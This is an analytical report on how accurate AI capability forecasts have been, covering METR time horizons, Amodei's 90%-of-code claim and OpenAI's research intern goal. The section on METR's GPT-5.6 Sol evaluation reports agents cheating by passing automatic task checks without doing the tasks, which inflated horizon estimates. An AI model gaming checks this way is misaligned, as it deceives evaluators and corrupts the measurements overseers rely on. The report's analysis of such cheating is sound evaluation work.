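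Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, which is another reason to expect slower growth. Frontier models' time horizons passed through that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the fast doublings since 2024 may have required little improvement. But horizons also grew quickly after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past that range.

The shape of the curve is also disputed. According to METR, an exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, argues that the measurements are compatible with several shapes of growth. Forecasts based on these shapes differ little over six months, but over several years they can differ more than forecasts based on the three rates in the table.

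### Why the test became hard in 2026

A 12-hour horizon is well established only if there are enough tasks both shorter and longer than 12 hours. METR's revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but human completion times are available for only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its launch.

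Good tasks are expensive to make, and one of the paper's authors explains in the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR made roughly the fewest that would give acceptable error bars. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

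With so few long tasks, small statistical choices began to affect the estimates noticeably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains an error that METR corrected on 3 March. Its software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon was overestimated. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

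An experiment in the same note shows how fragile these estimates are. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR's researcher changed all those failures to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain its other end. Without the failures, the curve can stay high for short tasks and then drop more steeply, which shortens the horizon.

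Two other checks lower the figure for Opus 4.6 further. The first uses only private tasks and gives a horizon of 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the difference came mostly from RE-Bench problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. The second corrects for errors in the human times, since one timed attempt in five is probably off by more than a factor of three. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include some whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the strongest models' horizons. A rough correction gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes, or 5 hours and 20 minutes on private tasks alone. METR's researcher considers these corrections very uncertain.

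Even the corrected estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes is 1.7 times the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time. It implies that horizons doubled about every 143 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with every 97 days on the uncorrected figure, so the corrections reduce the acceleration but don't eliminate it. The starting point stays near an hour because correcting for errors in human times makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

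Cheating became a bigger problem than any of these. An AI agent can sometimes pass a task's automatic check without doing the task. METR uses software to flag suspicious attempts, which several people review and decide how to score. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

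That is a factor of about 25, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Extending each trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to June 2026 gives about 5 hours for the seven-month trend, 16 hours for the four-month trend and 44 hours for the 89-day trend. The seven-month trend is again too low, but it isn't possible to tell from this result which of the other two is more accurate.

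Longer tasks would let METR measure stronger models, although the January revision suggests that new tasks can also change the measured growth rate. *BRIDGE* (2026) avoids timing people on every new task by estimating difficulty from AI models' results, then converting it into human time using tasks whose human times are already known. This would make long tasks much cheaper to add. But a task's estimated length would then depend partly on how well AI does on it, so a horizon based on these tasks would be a less independent measure of AI's ability.

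### Trends in general capability and benchmark scores

Forecasters can apply the same idea to other measures. Ho and colleagues tested it on the general capability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (on their original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65). Using only data available at the start of September 2024, they extended the trend in frontier scores by a year and compared it with the models that came out. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after the following month was a reasoning model, a type that did not exist when the forecast began.

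They deliberately chose the worst possible date for the method, just before reasoning models appeared. A small error under those conditions is encouraging, but the forecast covered only one year. When the researchers estimated from the data when the trend changed, they found April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Someone who expected the slower rate to continue would be about 0.34 units too low after one year and 1.0 after three, which is nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

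Detecting such a change while it is happening is harder. In simulated data, the researchers' method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also produced a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. A forecaster who switched to a faster rate at each alarm would often be wrong.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), published in February 2025, forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. The researchers first fitted a straight line to frontier models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models much like chess players, based on people's comparisons of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert a model's rating into a score on a particular benchmark.

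The researchers chose this method after testing six on older data, fitting each to earlier models and using it to predict the scores of later ones. The chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A version that replaced the Chatbot Arena rating with a combined score from several benchmarks had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but too few frontier models had the necessary scores.

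The outcomes in AI Digest's survey allow a comparison with both the trend and the survey's median respondent:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast | Survey median | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the formula and the survey gave nearly the same forecasts. The formula's errors of 6 and 16 points are together somewhat larger than its typical error in tests on older data. This is unsurprising because some of those tests looked only two months ahead, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they had little evidence about longer periods. They also expected reasoning models to make their forecasts too low, which happened for Cybench but not for SWE-bench Verified.

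The RE-Bench forecast was much worse than the survey's. It relied on scores for only eight models, which METR had tested without much effort at elicitation. Elicitation made a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set of tools and 62% with the best public one. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple tools, 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, but those can't be tested against a record score.

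They also forecast that a model would match the human experts' score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date but within the interval. The interval spanned nearly eight years, so the result was likely to fall within it, and it was too wide to help anyone plan.

### A shortage of independent measurements

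Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that the difficulty begins with the data, before any trend is fitted. He collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, intending to forecast capability from the computing power used in training, but only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies had stopped disclosing the compute behind their closed models, including all the closed models from 2026 in his sample, and none of his 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a time horizon.

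METR has published horizons for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its log. Costa used data from the revised suite, which may partly explain the gap. The gap also matters mainly for forecasts based on compute, since METR's trend and the forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues need only release dates. When Pimpale and colleagues tested methods on older data, the best one based on dates was more accurate than the best one based on compute. But release dates don't cause progress. A forecast based on them assumes that companies will keep increasing computing power and improving their methods as they have before, and it gives no warning if they stop.

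Costa's criticism of changing tests applies to every method. He compared the seven models with horizons on both of METR's suites and found that when the horizon doubled on the old suite, it went through about 1.2 doublings on the new one, growing by a factor of 2.3. A forecaster who joins old and new horizons into a single series will therefore see faster progress that comes only from the change of tasks. The estimate of 1.2 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between two suites would take about 31 models measured on both.

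By his count, 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection were METR's time horizons. The share depends on what he chose to include, and he doesn't claim to have covered the whole field. But 52 measurements that use the same tasks and statistical method are much weaker evidence than 52 independent ones. The error that METR corrected in March had affected all its horizons, and such errors are hard for outsiders to find if nobody else measures the same quantity.

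Costa wants forecasters to state the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the model may use, how they joined old and new results, and how they will score the forecast if the test changes. Stating these details would have made the forecasts in this section easier to judge, though not necessarily more accurate.

A wider range would have improved accuracy. In February 2025, a forecaster unsure whether horizons were doubling every seven months or every four could have used both rates to forecast a range of 3 hours 11 minutes to 7 hours 10 minutes for Opus 4.6's release date. METR's headline figure of about 12 hours is above that range, but the lowest of its corrected figures is inside it. With the same two rates, a two-year forecast would have ranged from about 11 to 64 hours, before allowing for any error in the starting point.

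## Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast how much code AI would soon write. Unlike time horizons and benchmark scores, this quantity had no agreed measure. He was answering an interviewer's question about AI and jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The first forecast came due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026.

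The forecast, like OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026, had a date but no rule for deciding whether it had come true. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Fortune (2025) reported it that week as a forecast about "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month version. Different readers have since taken it as a claim about all code anywhere, code at leading AI companies, lines of code, or how much of programmers' work AI would replace. Amodei had ruled out the last reading in the same answer, saying that programmers would still decide what a program should do, how it should fit with other people's code and whether its design was secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually but gave no date.

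### Lines of code at Anthropic

Amodei's forecast looks most accurate when applied only to his own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that engineers merged into the company's production software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

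Amodei was therefore forecasting a more than twentyfold rise within six months. In September 2025, as the deadline passed, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true of many teams but not uniformly.

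Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined these statements a little over seven months after the forecast and concluded that it had not come true. It estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines, and around 90% only on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all useful code, such as single-use scripts. The 50% figure is rough because Redwood Research based it on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic's staff, not on company records.

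Anthropic's later account supports the distinction. Anthropic says its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% covers only merged lines. It considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools. If Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, automatic tools wrote 10 and people wrote 8, Claude's share would be 82% of all merged lines but 91% of those written by either Claude or a person. Amodei never specified whether to count lines from automatic tools, so Anthropic could have been above or below 90% in May 2026.

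Redwood Research also tried to estimate how wrong Amodei had been. It interpreted "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months and a 65% chance of success within six. That left a 35% chance of a miss, which Redwood thought had occurred. Its reviewer, who had predicted a miss, guessed that his own forecast would have scored a little over one bit higher, meaning he would have given a miss slightly more than twice the probability. By this standard, Amodei's forecast was clearly wrong but not absurd. The reviewer expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei's forecast.

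Some individuals reached 90% sooner. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months, as Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026). Cherny builds the tool he was using, so he is far from a typical programmer.

### Figures from other companies

Google has published the longest series of these figures. On the *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024) of its parent company, Alphabet, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code. Alphabet's finance chief put the share at about 50% in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly. In April, Pichai gave a figure of 75% in *Cloud Next '26* (2026), up from 50% the previous autumn. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a looser estimate of 20% to 30%, which Crouse (2025) reported in *20%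 to 30% of Our Code Was Written by AI*. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites a figure from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that is similar to Anthropic's 80%.

| Company | Date | AI's share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | more than 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers reviewed and accepted |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | "maybe 20%, 30%" | Code in its repositories and some of its projects |
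| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | February 2026 | about 50% | Code that agents wrote and engineers reviewed |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | about 80% | Code that its models authored or co-authored |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | more than 80% | Merged lines attributable to Claude |

These figures are self-reported, and all four companies sell AI that writes code. The figures are also not comparable. Taken literally, Nadella's statement covers all the code in Microsoft's repositories, including code written before language models existed, whereas Google counts new code. "Co-authored" could include a file in which a person wrote most of the lines.

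Measurements of AI's share of code can also use different units. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* measured an earlier tool, which suggests how to finish a line, by dividing the characters engineers accepted from AI by the total they accepted and typed. The formula leaves out pasted text. If an engineer accepts 300 characters, types 300 and pastes 400, AI's share is 50% by this formula but 30% of the 1,000 characters added to the file. Pichai did not say whether his percentages use the same method.

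Percentages also make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. At 75%, AI writes three lines for every line a person writes, and at 90% it writes nine. More than thirteen months after the forecast, the ratio of AI-written to human-written code at Google still had to triple to reach the level Amodei had predicted would come within six months.

### All code, everywhere

There is far less evidence for the world as a whole. In early September 2025, a few days before the deadline, the technology news site The Information wrote that the forecast "hasn't panned out". It had asked Claude, which gave the forecast an F. Citing various surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence. Rahul Sonwalkar, the head of one startup, told the site he would not be surprised if AI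 wrote 90% of the code for the parts of a website that users see, but said the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

Company figures also suggest that the worldwide share was below 90%. AI wrote only about half of Google's new code that autumn, although the company had excellent models and strong reasons to use them. For the worldwide share to reach 90%, most other employers would have had to be far ahead of Google.

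By the twelve-month deadline, critics were less sure that the forecast was wrong. The technology blog Daring Fireball, in *Claim Chowder* (2026), had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it. On 13 March 2026 it concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines of code. It had no data for this, but argued that AI was producing apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built, so people could write as much code as before and still account for a small fraction of the total.

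Anthropic cites a statistic that makes this forecast plausible. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, or 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. If people were still making commits at the 2025 rate and AI was responsible for the whole increase, AI's share would be about 93%. That is a large assumption, since people may also be committing more often. Commits also range from one line to ten thousand, and GitHub hosts many experiments that nobody will ever use. The forecast may still have come true for raw volume at some point in 2026, but no independent count establishes this.

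### Why 90% of the code is not 90% of the work

Anthropic's figures suggest that much of Claude's code added to what people were already writing. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If a fifth of that was not Claude's, the remainder was 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. People wrote less than this, since the remainder includes automatically generated code and lines that the tracking missed. But Claude's share could still have passed 80% without people writing any less than before.

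Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it takes 30% of the working week, and AI now does 90% of it instantly. The engineer saves 27% of the week and can do about 1.4 times as much work, not ten times. The actual gain would be smaller because someone has to check the AI's work, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck.

Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code. One reader objected that good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of the code they merge, and said he would be surprised by anything less than a fourfold gain. In July 2026 METR (2026) listed reasons why the extra code might be worth less than it seems. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on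 minor code that they would never have written before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. And because making code with AI is fun, researchers may produce code that doesn't help their research. One version of METR's calculation, which assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, still gives a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. Anthropic put the overall gain to its research and development, a broader measure, at "well short of" twofold.

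Early in 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He expected AI to go on to write all the code, then do 90% and later all of today's software engineering tasks, including testing and writing memos. Demand for engineers might fall by 90% only after that. After Patel reminded him of a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. He had not predicted that AI would replace 90% of programming work, and anyone who read his forecast that way would have been badly wrong in September 2025, March 2026 and the summer of 2026.

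### Direction, date and scope

Amodei was more right about the direction than a cautious forecaster would have been. The expert panels' forecasts of benchmark scores roughly doubled the current values. Doubling AI's share of code at Anthropic at the time of Amodei's forecast would have given less than 10%. Redwood Research's estimate for October was 50%, so that forecast would have been about 40 percentage points too low, while Amodei's was about 40 points too high.

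Amodei got the date wrong by the measure with the best evidence, merged lines of code at Anthropic, and was probably at least eight months too early. If throwaway scripts count, his forecast may have been roughly on time, but outsiders can't check this. His twelve-month forecast is harder to judge because he said "may" without giving a probability, but by March 2026 neither Google nor Anthropic had published a company-wide figure close to "essentially all".

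Amodei's defence is weakest on scope. He was answering a question about jobs in general and spoke of "the world", and nobody listening would have taken him to mean one company of AI specialists. When he told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many of its customers, he was defending a narrower claim than the one he had made. Redwood Research, which had judged the forecast only by what happened at Anthropic, was more troubled by his failure to admit that he had been wrong than by the forecast itself. It noted that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate AI progress and to claim that its predictions were basically right. It also praised him for making a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, and worried that criticism would discourage other executives from doing the same.

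### How one company's experience misleads

Amodei's position inside an AI company could explain the error without a commercial motive. People in that position mostly see what a model can do for an expert and how much its developer uses it, both of which can differ from how much everyone else uses it. Anthropic's staff know the tools well and can use new models before the public. Redwood Research notes that they also have reasons to use AI as much as possible, including to test their own product. The customers they hear from most are probably enthusiasts too.

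A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code for a tenth of programmers, 50% for another three-tenths and 20% for the rest. If everyone produces the same amount of code, the overall share is 36%, although people in the first group see 90%. If AI instead lets the first group produce eight times as much as everyone else, the overall share rises to 58%, yet most programmers still write 80% of their code themselves. An insider citing the total and an ordinary programmer citing daily experience would then both be correct.

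In the interview with Patel, Amodei gave reasons for slow adoption. A programmer at a startup can start using Claude Code immediately, but a large company must get approval from its lawyers and security staff, justify the cost to managers who know little about AI, and then train perhaps 3,000 developers. He expects large companies to follow many months after startups, which is still faster than they usually adopt new technology.

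Adoption took time even at Anthropic, which had none of these obstacles. AI was writing about 90% of the code on some teams by October 2025, and seven months later the company-wide share was above 80%. Amodei's forecast allowed three to six months both for the models to become good enough and for the rest of the world to start using them.

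## OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, seven months after Amodei's forecast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI graded its own goal, whereas other people graded Amodei's forecast because he never said how to decide whether it had come true.

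### The definition in 2025 and in 2026

The original description of the intern was loose, and neither Pachocki nor Altman named a test it would have to pass. According to The Decoder, the intern would significantly accelerate human research, while the 2028 system would run research projects on its own. Pachocki added that the AI researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

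By March 2026, the definition of the intern included task length. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an intern that could do work that would take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that the company had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

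The "few days" part was public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent it after seeing its results. "Well-defined" and "under human direction" make the goal easier, though both are fair descriptions of what interns do. More importantly, the definition no longer requires the system to accelerate research significantly. OpenAI did say that many of its staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but an impression is much easier to get than a measurement. The definition also sets no success rate, so it could cover a system that finishes only one three-day task in ten as well as one that finishes nine.

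Altman soon dropped the qualifications. According to Constantin (2026), he told developers at a company event on 29 September, "We now have an AI research intern."

### Why a target is not a forecast

A target differs from a forecast of what will happen, because a company can sensibly set a target that it has only a 30% chance of reaching. Altman called the dates plausible, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, and he warned on X that OpenAI might fail completely. But a reporter at The Information described the intern as a "very specific prediction".

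OpenAI can influence whether it reaches its own target by assigning more people and chips to it, or by interpreting the target generously if it is vague. Reaching it would therefore be stronger evidence that the company can deliver than that it can foresee how fast AI will improve. If OpenAI misses the target, it may have misjudged the technology or changed its priorities.

OpenAI's September announcement was a claim about the present, so its value depends on how well others can check it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company chose the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result. Steinhardt's forecasters, by contrast, had to predict published scores under rules he had fixed in advance.

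### What OpenAI's data show

Much of the September evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes, and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours spent on a failed attempt add as much to the total as eight hours spent on a successful one.

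Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had more computing power as well. The drop in requests on an internal channel for technical help is more convincing evidence, as OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where requests had risen to match. One team stopped holding its help sessions. Agents seem to have taken over some of this technical help, which is work an intern might do.

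OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The definition of an intern allows for human direction, but it mentions a few days, and these tasks would take a person one working day at most.

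Ramez Naam, whose criticism of METR's chart also draws on OpenAI's figures, read the September data as showing roughly flat performance on real research tasks. OpenAI published a second instalment on 18 November, again titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
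| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation shows how Naam can have a point despite the apparent rapid progress in these numbers. If the tasks in the two rows typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's curve to each month shows that the length of task at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which makes the curve flatter, so the point where it reaches 80% hardly moves. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, whether someone sees fast progress or very little in this data could depend on how reliable they need agents to be.

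On the same October curve, agents have about a 17% chance of completing a three-day task (24 working hours) without help. If that is roughly right, OpenAI's intern can do the work OpenAI defines for it, but usually fails without help.

OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may also come from a change in what researchers ask agents to do, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift is a real possibility, because OpenAI's September data show that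 monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew notably between January and August. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

The evidence on where research ideas come from fits the role of an intern better than that of a researcher. When OpenAI staff named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea came from a person but only started working well after Codex suggested a change.

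OpenAI's staff value the tools. In one small poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Taken literally, that means six people with agents are worth at least ten without them. However, these are answers to hypothetical questions.

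If agents were greatly accelerating research, OpenAI's models should eventually improve faster. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, which is a modest difference and far below the near-doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic. The two rates also come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. Most of OpenAI's trend predates its claim to have an intern, so later models will be a better test.

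OpenAI has a reasonable case that it met the goal by its own definition. It is unclear whether the intern fits the description OpenAI gave in October 2025, because the company hasn't measured how much the intern speeds up research overall.

### Warnings about dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's warnings about the risks of its upcoming models have been more accurate than most forecasts about AI. The company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has two main thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm considerably easier, and "Critical" if it could create new ones.

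| Threshold | Warning | Release of the first model treated as reaching it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | 18 June 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| High, cybersecurity | 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 days |
| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 27 days |

Anyone who took these warnings seriously would have been right to expect a more dangerous model within two months. But the warnings are weak evidence of foresight, because a company can test a model well before releasing it, and OpenAI's August warning was explicitly about a model it already had. The warnings also set no deadline after which they could be judged wrong.

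OpenAI also decides when a model has reached a threshold. It treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High cybersecurity rating as a precaution. This caution is sensible when the danger is serious, but a company that warns its models are approaching a threshold and then assigns the rating as a precaution will usually appear to have forecast correctly.

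### Developers who expected too much or too little

Developers did worse when they forecast how quickly agents would become useful at work. In January 2025 Altman wrote in his essay *Reflections* that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The same month Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could work as a mid-level engineer.

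Agents were writing a lot of code by the end of 2025, but the 15% to 20% speedup that Amodei estimated early in 2026 is far less than an extra engineer would add. Altman's statement is hard to judge as right or wrong because he said "may". Zuckerberg's statement was firmer, and in July 2026 he said agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected.

Anthropic made the opposite mistake and underestimated demand. It had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but Amodei said in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. That rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued all year, so it makes the error look larger than it was. Over one quarter, tenfold annual growth multiplies demand by about 1.8, and 80-fold annual growth multiplies it by about three. At the end of March, Anthropic therefore had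 about 1.7 times the demand it had planned for, not eight times.

The first-quarter pace didn't last. OpenAI accounted for about $20 billion of the $30.4 billion in combined annualised revenue that it, Anthropic and xAI had at the end of 2025, so Anthropic had at most about $10 billion. The planned growth would have raised that to $42 billion by mid-August, and 80-fold annual growth would have raised it to $155 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter was about $67 billion, or 1.6 times the plan. If these figures are right, nearly all of the error arose in the first three months, and Anthropic has since grown at roughly the planned rate. The error still mattered, because data centres take longer than a quarter to build.

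Developers have also underestimated their own research. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that it expected AI to be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. If OpenAI's disputed Navier–Stokes proof holds up, AI made a major discovery in mathematics about two years earlier than the company expected. Even without that proof, the better results among the 722 manuscripts would be hard to call very small if they survive checking.

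Altman and Zuckerberg expected agents to change ordinary work sooner than the agents did, but OpenAI expected scientific results later than it now claims to have achieved them, so these errors don't show that companies consistently exaggerate. A mathematician can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it, but an employer has to reorganise work around an agent that is good at some parts of a job and bad at others.

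### What developers expect for 2027 and 2028

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if the trend in time horizons holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take people weeks. Its co-founder Jack Clark went further in an Oxford lecture that he published in May as *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). According to a summary by daily.dev, he predicted discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027 and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, by 2028. That month he also put the chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Those probabilities are much easier to score than a target, though people will still have to agree on what counts as human involvement.

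Anthropic's staff are less united than such statements suggest. Zvi reports in *AI #191* that about 58% of them expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. He thinks the share of staff who expect it should be above 95%, because he considers the discovery clearly more likely than not, though not certain. The result is also surprising because Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. If that forecast were on course, nearly everyone who works there should think a single such discovery by 2027 is likely.

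OpenAI's main commitment for 2028 is still to build an automated researcher by March. In September it reported strong progress. Building a researcher is much harder than building an intern because a researcher has to choose problems and recognise promising results, and OpenAI's staff still think they do both better than AI. One of them, who works on the early stage of training, had no confidence that this advantage would last long. High-level planning also made up very little of what agents produced in August.

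The definition may change again before then. Asked in October 2025 when human-level AI would arrive, Altman said OpenAI would build a true automated researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025). A useful definition would state in advance how long the projects are, how often the system must succeed and who will judge the results.

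In a podcast interview in late October 2026, Altman said that the methods behind OpenAI's mathematical results would probably also work for research, according to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026). But he also said that one mathematical problem had required about $10 million of computing power. A company might pay that much for a famous theorem, but not for the hundreds of small decisions in an ordinary research project. Research is also harder to evaluate than a formal proof, which a program can check, because deciding whether an experiment was worth running takes judgement.

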